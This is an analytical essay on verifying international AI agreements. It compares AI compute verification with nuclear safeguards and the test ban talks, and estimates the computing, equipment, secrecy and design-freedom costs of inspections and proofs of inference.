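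The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It encourages designers to plan for these inspections from the start, a practice it calls safeguards by design. *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* (Mayhew, 2024) describes how designers give inspectors access to all nuclear material, limit the routes by which it could leave, and set clear boundaries around the areas where inspectors compare what went in with what came out. These measures affect the layout of the plant as well as its records.

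Supporters of planning for inspections early argue that it costs less than retrofitting. In the 1980s the IAEA began to consider wide use of monitoring equipment that works without an inspector present, in plants where savings from fewer inspections would cover the cost within three years. Former IAEA officials recalled that installing it was "costly, time consuming" and disruptive for operators, and that the compromises involved made safeguards less effective. The IAEA now lists a lower risk of expensive retrofits as a benefit of early planning.

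There is less evidence of actual savings. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, concluded in 2023 that safeguards by design had a positive net effect for its eVinci microreactor, after weighing added costs, delays and uncertainty against the chance to sell in more countries. But Westinghouse was assessing its own product, and Mayhew gives no figure for the savings. The retrofits show that adding equipment late can be expensive, but not how much an early design would have cost.

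Few reactor designers have taken up safeguards by design. By 2022, developers in 18 countries were working on more than 80 designs for small modular reactors. Mayhew writes that most developers of these and other advanced reactors either do not know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them. No state was on record as requiring safeguards by design for a licence. However, FANC (2022), the Belgian nuclear regulator, reports that Finnish law requires operators to contact the authorities early about safeguards, and that Belgium informally expects the same. Neither arrangement requires operators to build a plant in a certain way.

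The binding rules also concern information. Until 1992, a state had to give the IAEA preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The IAEA's board then moved the deadline to when the state decides to build or authorises construction. Inspectors can now raise problems while the design is still easy to change, but they can't require the designer to fix them.

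Mayhew says safeguards by design has been adopted slowly because no one takes responsibility for it. The IAEA cannot require it or endorse a particular reactor, governments leave the matter to industry, and industry looks to the IAEA. Many designers also work in countries that have nuclear weapons and so do not have to accept full safeguards. Their customers abroad do, but designers may not consider those customers' obligations until late. Another difficulty, according to Idaho National Laboratory, is that companies want safeguards requirements settled early, perhaps in the preliminary design, but the approach for large and complex plants often keeps changing until shortly before start-up.

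Stronger pressure can change design practice, as it did for safety. The US Department of Energy reviewed its practices between 2005 and 2008, then adopted standards for building safety into designs from the start. A later study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Mayhew cites, found much stronger pressure for this than for safeguards, including from senior managers who would not let the effort fail.

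Uptake may also be low because developers pay for the early design work, while much of the later saving goes to operators and the IAEA. The treaty behind these inspections is still in force, so nobody can yet say whether the practice would survive without it. But a plant built with a layout suited to inspection will probably keep that layout for its working life.

### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

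In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union changed the scope of the treaty instead of making nuclear testing easier to verify. They had set out to ban all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In an account published by ADST (2016), a diplomatic history association, an American participant recalled that his side would accept no plan without such visits.

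The dispute was ultimately about the number of visits each year. The figures below come from Time's chronology of the talks, the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and an April 1963 press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections required | None |
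| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years, or about 4 a year | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Inspections required for a full ban | None |

The entry for December 1962 reflects a misunderstanding. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. The conversation had been informal, without an interpreter.

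Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the figures of three and seven visits were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical findings. Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as spying, and the Americans thought three would leave too many tremors unexplained.

The two sides also explored using automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would have recorded tremors inside each country and reduced the need for visits. Soviet and American scientists had supported the idea. Khrushchev had mentioned two or three stations, but President Kennedy replied that far more would be necessary, and his science adviser warned that the stations could not replace inspections. During ten private meetings in January 1963, described in a US State Department *Editorial Note*, Soviet negotiators handed over a list of 73 existing seismic stations,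 and both sides supplied data on background noise at possible sites. The Soviet side then ended the meetings.

On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Another US State Department *Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators saw no use in arguing and said they would accept a ban without inspections in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments signed that treaty on 5 August. The same month, the US Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

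The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted, and it did not require states to redesign weapons or pay for inspections. But it let them keep testing underground, where verification was hardest. Although detection later improved, this was not enough to secure a full ban. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of 300 sensor stations that is now the main check on nuclear tests and has had no known major failures. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all tests and allow on-site inspections, was still not on track to enter into force when the paper was written.

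### Where the comparison with AI holds

The basic task of checking an inventory is similar. The IAEA asks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete, a distinction Baker and colleagues used as the starting point for their AI framework. The nuclear record shows why both matter. Baker notes that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it after discovering that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

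In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each, discussing three examples at length. Her criteria are technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and the time required.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
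|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, refreshed twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

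The hardware list is the closest of the three to the chip registry that compute accounting needs. Krawec rates it low because no international body can demand it, not because counting the equipment would be difficult. The open-source database scores well largely because researchers could build it without permission from any state or developer. None of the three would require a different chip or model, which is consistent with the missile treaties, where most of the new duties concerned information.

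SALT II's functional differences may also have a counterpart in the slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between pods of inference chips. Inspectors could see these links, which would also make the pods bad at training. The links would therefore be a stronger sign of what the pods are for than a label on the building, though they would be easier to reverse than most changes to an aircraft.

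Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. An early AI agreement that covered only records from large data centres could be similarly useful if it gave inspectors authority and experience that a later agreement could build on.

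### Where it fails

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that no equivalent measurement exists for what an AI model can do. Judging a highly capable model may also require ability comparable to the model's, a problem that doesn't arise when counting centrifuges. This objection matters less for a limit on FLOP.

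Satellites were enough to check for a strakelet, and they can also find many large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving one. AI equipment also changes faster than missiles. An exemption for an existing missile could matter for decades, but developers replace their leading chips within a few years, so a similar exemption for existing chips would soon cover little of the most advanced work.

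The states under inspection would also be different under the US-China rule. The treaty behind the IAEA's safeguards allows five countries, including the US and China, to keep nuclear weapons, and those countries choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. START I is a better precedent in this respect, but it covered weapons that governments owned and paid for. Private companies own most of the leading American AI systems, so the government would have to require the companies to make the changes or pay for the changes itself.

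Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Arms control can teach negotiators how to weigh evidence and access, including what inspections might reveal to a rival. But some nuclear treaties also relied on both sides accepting rough equality and knowing that each could destroy the other. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has no such reason to accept limits, however easy they are to verify.

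## What verifiability costs

Checking compliance with an AI agreement would take computing time, equipment and staff. It would also reveal some information to a rival and leave developers less free to change what they build. Researchers have measured the computing time required and estimated some of the equipment costs. They have made almost no estimates of the loss of secrecy or freedom, which probably matters more to governments and developers.

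### Computing time

When a verifier checks a random sample of a model's answers, the extra computing is

share of answers checked × cost of one check,

where a cost of 1 means as much computing as the original answer took. Re-running an answer costs about 1. Proving it costs 70 to 95 with today's best systems, judging by the tests of FlashProve and Sable. Proving one answer in 1,000 therefore adds 7% to 9.5% to the computing an operator needs for inference, while re-running one in 1,000 adds about 0.1%. Neither figure includes the cost of recording the answers.

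Making inference repeatable can require far more compute than the re-runs. In general-purpose software, batch-invariant kernels reduce throughput by a quarter to a half, so the operator needs 33% to 100% more chips for the same workload. Recording batch sizes, by contrast, adds almost no overhead.

| Requirement | Extra chips per 1,000 serving users |
|---|---|
| Re-run one answer in 1,000 | 1 |
| Prove one answer in 1,000 | 70–95 |
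| Use general-purpose batch-invariant kernels | 333–1,000 |
| Prove every answer | 70,000–95,000 |

Proofs take much less computation if the verifier checks a fixed number of answers instead of a fixed share. For example, Cankaya's sample of 3,200 answers would probably catch a prover that had falsified 0.1% of its answers. At FlashProve's published speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 short requests in a little over eight hours, although by default each proof confirms only one token.

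Checking one answer in 1,000 catches much smaller frauds than checking a fixed sample. Out of a billion answers, it would probably expose a prover that had falsified 3,000, whereas the fixed sample is reliable only when about a million are false. The extra 7% to 9.5% is justified if a few thousand undeclared answers could do serious harm, but hard to justify if the parties are worried only about large-scale use.

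Operators would pay for this computing and pass on what they could to their customers.

### Equipment and inspectors

Cankaya's goal is for recording and re-running equipment to cost at most 10% of what the chips cost, and ideally 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. Cankaya chose them as design goals, not estimates, because political and commercial acceptance will probably depend on a low price, but also argues that even a huge cost would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe.

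Inspections need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they are labour-intensive, hard to scale and cannot monitor continuously. The number of inspectors depends heavily on the agreement. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors covered occasional checks of chips around the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would need many more. It calls for continuous on-site verification and would require American and Chinese inspectors to be present to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP. It cites the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring on this scale.

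The United States and China would fund the draft treaty's central budget, at least at first, but the expense is unlikely to stop them from joining. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves the monitoring budget out of its model of arms control because that budget is typically negligible compared with the cost of arming or fighting.

The burden on owners of small clusters could be heavier. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some owners would have to move their chips into a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving the chips again. If the US government seized chips to consolidate them, it would have to compensate the owners, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

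Small clusters are also harder to find. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 are likely to be quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cautions that its own figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, though intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

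Some of this spending might save money elsewhere. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that a company could use one set of verification tools to show that it complies with its own standards, domestic law and an international agreement. This is plausible, but Harack does not estimate the savings.

### What access reveals

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. Let t be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. It has to be high enough to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum, t_min. But more intrusive monitoring also reveals more about the first state's defences. Beyond some level, t_max, the second state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections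 is possible only if

t_min ≤ t_max.

A stronger temptation to cheat raises the minimum transparency a treaty needs (t_min). Other secrets close to what the inspectors need to see lower the maximum a state can accept (t_max). If spies and satellites can provide the minimum on their own, the states can do without inspections and avoid the risk of exposing those secrets.

Iraq is a clear example of how inspections can threaten the government being inspected. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Full access would therefore have helped the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons, and this misreading contributed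 to the war in 2003.

States also hide how little they have. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had fallen. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces.

AI data centres have both features that make this trade-off severe. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work, and they may handle secret government work. Even a simple chip registry could reveal that a country had fewer working chips than its rivals believed. Such disclosures would harm governments and developers, and the harm would be hard to reverse because rivals would keep the information.

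In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make detection almost certain and both would save the cost of an arms race. This result may not carry over to AI. In the model, arming is purely an expense, whereas training an AI system can also bring in revenue and produce useful tools, so a state gives up more by agreeing to a limit.

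### When better detection makes things worse

Daley argues that better detection in AI verification can expose more sensitive information, and so make an agreement harder to reach. The tools that find a prohibited training run can also reveal sensitive information in records that look harmless. A series of signed statements about chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, hiring data and power use, and store them until better AI can analyse them.

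A government that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival is then less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which revives the original fear. Evidence alone can't end this dispute, just as it didn't settle the number of inspections in 1963. Daley's other example from the test-ban debates is the possibility of muffling an explosion in an underground cavity. Opponents could treat any remaining doubt as disqualifying, while supporters could reply that such a test would be hard to carry out and damaging to the violator if discovered.

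*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) also considers politics, rather than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification. The nuclear cases it compares support this. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles entered into force with extremely intrusive inspections, while the comprehensive test ban still has not entered into force, even though it relies mainly on remote sensors.

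The INF talks also show that better monitoring can make an agreement easier to reach. The first round stalled over an American proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere", which even US officials eventually decided was too risky for their own secrets. In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides then considered the risk mild enough to accept. The sensor helped because it reduced what inspectors learned, while the improvements that worry Daley let a rival learn more from the same data.

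### How far privacy-preserving checks help

Harack responds to the secrecy problem by arguing that computers can do the checking. A human inspector may remember anything they see, but the two sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it reports only an agreed result. Isolated re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs use this principle to protect weights and training data. Harack accepts that existing confidential computing might not withstand a determined attempt to break it by the United States or China. For state secrets, he would rely on a jointly verified data centre, which states would still have to build.

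These methods do much less to protect information about the chips that run a workload. A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights, but the rival may still learn from other parts of the agreement where the chips are, how many there are and when they are busy. Daley would therefore require every monitoring channel to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that this can work against a state, and points out that no such safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

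Cankaya's system still depends on guards and inspectors. A rival might recruit one of them, so Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

False alarms could also lead an honest prover to reveal some of its secrets. When a check fails, Cankaya wants the two sides to follow an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage until they find the cause. A more sensitive monitor that raises more false alarms would trigger more of these investigations. This is one practical way Daley's concern could come true. A low false-alarm rate is therefore valuable for secrecy as well as convenience.

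Users would bear some of the risk too, because a prover has to keep their requests in case the verifier selects them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes how hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable and data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that contained patient information. Verification caused neither incident, but records are more likely to leak if they are kept for longer.

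The same paper also describes a limit on proofs. Ideally, a proof would be zero-knowledge and succinct (short and quick to check). Earlier research found limits on succinct proofs for computations that consult an outside source the proof treats as a black box, even when nothing has to stay secret. This could matter for AI agents that depend on other companies' services.

### Less freedom to change designs

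The draft treaty contains the most detailed published restrictions on how developers work. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and during the run it could make only small changes of types that inspectors had approved in advance. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so these rules would affect many organisations besides the leading laboratories.

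Verification does not require all of this. The draft also bans research into more capable general AI, and treats an unapproved technique as evidence that someone has broken the ban. The US-China rule counts only FLOP. It would require developers to declare their code and keep it reproducible, but would not need a list of approved techniques.

Any verification system that depends on known software will slow down updates. Suppose a developer finds a way to serve its model with 10% less computing, but approval takes a month. The delay costs about 0.8% of a year's computing bill. If the developer found an improvement of that size every month, it would always be running software one improvement out of date and would pay about 11% more for computing than it would without the delay. Delaying a security fix could do more damage than either of these losses.

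Separating training from inference makes both easier to check, but it can leave chips idle. Suppose users need 10,000 chips at the busiest hour and 6,000 on average. An operator that can switch chips between jobs could use the spare 4,000, on average, for training. With a strict separation, 40% of its inference capacity would be idle on average, though it could use some of that for less urgent inference work. Far fewer chips would be idle if demand were steady.

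The draft would also let inspectors limit the speed of chips, their numerical precision and the connections between them. Limits on connections would restrict training across several sites, which developers may want when no single site has enough power or chips. The treaty's authority could also order a country to move its chips to fewer sites. For developers, this could mean waiting for a larger data centre or training a smaller model.

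Such limits may not hold developers back much yet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. If distributed training becomes as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume, verifiers will have more reason to insist on a restriction, which will also hold developers back more.

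Developers would bear most of these costs. Their customers would share them through higher prices and slower improvements.

### Switching the chips off instead

These drawbacks look smaller when compared with those of an agreement whose parties want strong assurance but have no technical way to get it. Under the draft treaty, owners must turn off their chips if the available methods can't show that the chips aren't being used for prohibited work. If states also can't monitor chip production, the draft's commentary suggests banning new AI chips altogether, and acknowledges that this would mean losing their benefits.

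For an operator with a fixed number of chips, proving one answer in 1,000 leaves at least 91% of its computing for users. Proving every answer leaves 1% to 1.4%, so proofs are a practical alternative to closing the data centre only if the operator proves a sample of its answers.

A shutdown helps protect the prover's secrets, because inspectors can see that a building draws almost no power without learning anything about the models inside. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the years between the world wars. The great powers could have made limits on armies much easier to monitor by banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, but the cost to their economies could have been too high. A shutdown would likewise give up most of what the chips are worth.

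States also have options between these extremes. They can rely on intelligence agencies, as they did under the naval treaties, or on whistleblowers and interviews. They can also accept an agreement with little verification, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which, as Daley notes, still has no standing system of international inspections. A shutdown is the right comparison only if the parties insist on more certainty than these methods provide.

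Interviews and other checks on people have their own drawbacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 ways of checking limits on research by their likely benefits and drawbacks, and counts loss of privacy among the drawbacks. By the draft treaty's estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would restrict, and they would bear much of the intrusion.

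### Chip prices and surveillance

The treaty's drafters concede several costs. The world would forgo some beneficial uses of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Verification might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse some of their new powers. The lost lead and the forgone uses come from halting AI development, so they would remain even if verification were free. Verification itself creates the risk of leaks and contributes to the costs to industry and the risk of abuse.

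The authors argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than an agreement would, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could hold power permanently. They would limit abuse of the agreement's new powers through shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely without an agreement. Anyone who doubts that will see little benefit to justify the new powers.

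A similar dispute followed Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US-Chinese agreement. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register AI chips and accept inspections. Either government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Critics called this a "global panopticon".

The essay on Astral Codex Ten defends the plan by comparing it with the rules for addictive medicines, which require similar registration and inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and shortages but don't raise prices much. The essay guesses that AI chips would cost "a few percent" more. It says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, which would cancel out a 3% increase in about a month.

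That guess isn't based on a calculation, and it covers registration and inspection but not scarcity. The draft treaty would allow limits on the number of chips produced each year, which could raise prices much more. Chip buyers would pay the higher prices, and manufacturers would lose sales.

The essay argues that inspecting a few large companies doesn't require watching ordinary people, and that governments already monitor bank payments far more closely. That comparison shows that the new monitoring would be modest by existing standards, but critics can reasonably object to adding more. The essay also concedes some real losses. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. It might also tax consumer electronics if production were on course to double, because enough ordinary devices could then train a leading model.

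The spread of monitoring also depends on progress in algorithms. The paper proposing the draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. It argues that the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would reach a single chip in about two and a half years and would eventually cover ordinary computers. The paper describes monitoring those as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and gives this as one reason to restrict research instead.

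## Would verification favour inspectable designs?

If states start checking one another's AI, developers might come to prefer systems that are easy to check. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. States will adopt rules on AI that need checking.
2. Some designs are cheaper to check than others, or give away fewer secrets.
3. This advantage is worth more than the performance the design loses.
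4. No other way of checking would leave the design alone.
5. Developers will use the design outside the facilities that a treaty covers.

The first four premises would be enough to change the data centres under inspection, but the rest of the industry would change only if the fifth were also true. Needing so many premises makes the argument weaker than it looks. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. "Design" here covers chips, networks, software and records as well as the model, and the argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

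### Rules that need checking

No state has yet accepted an AI rule that gives a rival a technical way to check compliance, but interest in such rules is growing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed the July letter on pacing AI, or deliberately controlling how fast it becomes more capable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon, but writes that no one knows what it would mean in practice and that policymakers may choose a flawed version. Some rule therefore looks likely, though it is hard to predict which.

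The first verification regime may be domestic. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he supports some binding rules, as Lifland (2026) recounts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under these rules, developers would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

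An auditor checking a waiting period would need to know what the developer's chips were doing, even though the waiting period doesn't limit computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that nearly all restrictions on the inputs to AI research require this knowledge, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore wants companies to start by reporting how they use their computing and having outside auditors verify the reports.

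An agreement between states is less certain. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, describes the plan as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Timewell (2026), a company column for business readers, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. Plan A is unusually ambitious, so some agreement that needs verification should be more likely than that.

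Better verification tools could make an agreement more likely. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres turn back on, so countries would give up less by signing. Harack and colleagues also argue that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later. If so, some inspectable equipment may have to be built before the rules that are supposed to create demand for it.

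### What is easy to check

The second premise is much less doubtful. Clusters that only serve users are easier to check than mixed ones, and models with few active weights are easier to prove. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that confidential computing is typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, so a smaller model is also easier to test without exposing it.

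Most of the useful features concern how a facility runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future, including the amount of computing, its division between training and inference, its location, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety evaluations. A developer could make most of these easier to check without changing how its model works.

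A design may also be safer to check because it lets the verifier use a cruder instrument. According to the same workshop summary, power sensors give only a noisy, coarse picture of a data centre. This can be an advantage between rival states because it reveals less. An operator whose permitted work has a distinctive pattern of power use might satisfy a verifier with these readings, without revealing its code.

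### What the design gives up

A company acting alone would have little reason to slow down its chips to make inspection easier. A treaty changes this in two ways. First, if the United States and China each give up 10% of their throughput, neither falls behind the other, although a country outside the treaty gains on both. Second, the alternative to slower chips may be a shutdown, which would be far worse for an operator.

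The rule may also burden a developer far more than the checks do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two example disclosures to show the effect of limiting research that makes AI more capable. In these examples, pacing cuts such research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, with 51% then going to serving customers. A company that has accepted a change this large is unlikely to object much to using another 1% of its computing to keep records.

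Even so, developers will choose the least burdensome feature that satisfies the verifier. For example, an operator who needs to make answers repeatable would rather log batch sizes than use slower kernels. Operators would favour fixed software versions and complete job records for the same reason.

Verification does not favour strictly separating training from inference, because the verifier gets most of the benefit while the operator pays for the chips that this leaves idle. Operators would therefore be unlikely to adopt the separation unless the treaty required it or someone compensated them.

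### Access instead of redesign

Inspectors with enough access can often work with equipment that nobody designed for inspection. Scher and Thiergart argue that increased access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, a chip that proves its own location needs suitable hardware, which may mean a second processor, and probably better protection against tampering. Inspectors could instead start immediately by visiting the data centre, counting the chips already there and setting up cameras.

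Verification equipment outside the chips can also work without changes to the model. Probes that measure electrical current need access only to the power cables, and network taps record traffic whatever the model's internal structure. Cankaya writes that the recorded evidence could identify every pass through a model, along with the hardware that ran it and when. Exact re-running doesn't need a special model either, as long as the operator records the settings. If these methods work at scale, a developer has little reason to redesign its model for verification.

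One reply is that adding assurance afterwards costs more than planning for it. The AViD workshop, which brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, gives this some support. Its summary links retrofitting or replacing data-centre hardware with security concerns, cost and delay. That could be an argument for building verification in from the start, as safeguards by design tries to do for nuclear plants.

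But the open question in *AViD Workshop 2026* is how to design verification systems that need no retrofit. One proposal, from Mauricio Baker of RAND, would have a data centre answer challenges about the contents of its memory, or prove that it has erased them. A verifier could use the answers to help establish what the data centre is doing. The workshop is therefore evidence that retrofits are a burden, but it doesn't show that developers would respond by building inspectable chips, because they might prefer methods that work with the chips they have.

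A verifier might still need outside sensors even with inspectable chips, in which case redesigning the chips would save it less. According to the same summary, signed statements from hardware in a rival's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state, and external measurement is likely to be more robust against some kinds of manipulation.

Access also has limits, because a government may refuse to admit inspectors, and inspectors who are admitted may learn secrets. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computers needed for re-running work "a tall order". They also want development of inference-only chips and hardware-enabled guarantees to start early, even though inspections could begin before this hardware is ready. This suggests using access until better equipment is ready, and perhaps for longer if the equipment works less well than hoped.

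The external methods also require some changes, because they depend on monitored links, good logs and stable workloads. The claim that no substitute exists is therefore wrong about the model, at least for rules on computing, and doubtful about the chips, but much closer to the truth about the data centre's network, scheduling software and records.

### Beyond the inspected data centres

Whether a feature spreads beyond inspected systems depends largely on how much of its cost is in the design and how much is in each copy. A security feature on a chip is expensive to design but may add little to the cost of each copy, so a manufacturer might put it in every chip instead of selling two versions. Similarly, once a developer has written logging software for an inspected data centre, using it elsewhere is often easier than maintaining a second system.

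Guards, sealed rooms and slow links between pods of chips, by contrast, restrict the operator every day at every site, so nobody would choose them where no rule required them. An agreement covering only large data centres could therefore change the software and chips used almost everywhere while leaving most buildings as they were.

Domestic law could extend the effect. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic regulation, and the disclosures Lifland proposes would apply without a treaty. Secret military computing could have the opposite effect. A government that expects inspectors to ask for records has a reason to keep as few records as possible of its most sensitive work, unless the agreement covers that work too.

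### Other reasons for the same features

Developers and chip makers already have reasons to build many of these features. Confidential computing protects cloud customers, and the main push for chips that report their location comes from US efforts to stop smuggling. Repeatable arithmetic helps keep reinforcement learning stable. It also helps engineers debug, because faults are easier to find when they can be reproduced.

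Customers may want proof of which model answered them. Anthropic points out that users cannot reliably tell from the answer alone. A service that passes requests on to models might secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the text on its way to the user. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also begins with cloud customers who have no guarantee that the intended model produced their answers. Regulators and insurers may want similar assurance, according to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement for the May workshop.

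These motives make inspectable features more likely to spread, but they also make a treaty's influence hard to identify. If most AI chips in 2030 can sign a statement about their software, arms control may have had nothing to do with it. A treaty's influence would show more clearly in features that no customer would ask for, such as slow links between pods of inference chips, network taps that two rival governments have both examined, and chip designs that one country has opened to the other's engineers.

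Commercial versions also tend to fall short of what a treaty needs. A customer wants to know that one answer came from the right model and doesn't usually care what the other chips in the building were doing. Companies design cloud security mainly to protect against intruders, not against the state that controls the building. A treaty might affect these features mainly by strengthening them and extending them to every job.

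### How the rule shapes the design

Different rules would reward different features.

| Rule | What it would reward |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | A complete chip registry, logged chip-hours and repeatable training |
| Inference only | Fixed weights, separate clusters and slow links between pods |
| Cap on computing for capabilities research | A recorded purpose for every job |
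| Waiting period before a new model assists research | Records of which model each internal job used |
| Limit on what a model can do | Secure access for testers, and proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Rule on how a model behaves | Readable reasoning, and training records that outsiders can examine |

A cap on capabilities research could reach far into a company's organisation. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, each company would keep a database accounting for all its computing. An entry could include the type of work, the user, the kind of chip, the chip-hours, the model and the data. Someone would then have to decide whether the job counts as capabilities research. Measuring its power use would not settle this, because the same training code might be part of a safety experiment or an attempt to build a stronger model.

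Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of these records is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to exploit gaps in the records. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company would find such audits easier if it gave each project one clear purpose and kept each project's computing separate.

An inference-only rule could affect the model more directly. To repeat an answer, a verifier needs the approved weights and the input. At three bytes per token, a million tokens of input take up about 3 megabytes. To repeat a training step, the verifier needs the state left by the previous step, which is about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. That state is more than a million times as large as the input, and it changes with every step.

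This difference helps to separate inference from training only while the weights stay fixed. If a model adjusted its own weights after each conversation, serving users would be a form of training. An inference-only rule would probably discourage developers from deploying such a model, even if users preferred it. The rule would then influence model design without making the model's answers easier to explain.

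Governments may not know which rule they will want in five years. This is a reason to keep general records of the kind Cankaya proposes, which a verifier could use to check several rules. But more detailed records contain more secrets, so a state might prefer narrow ones, even though it would have to replace them if the rule changed.

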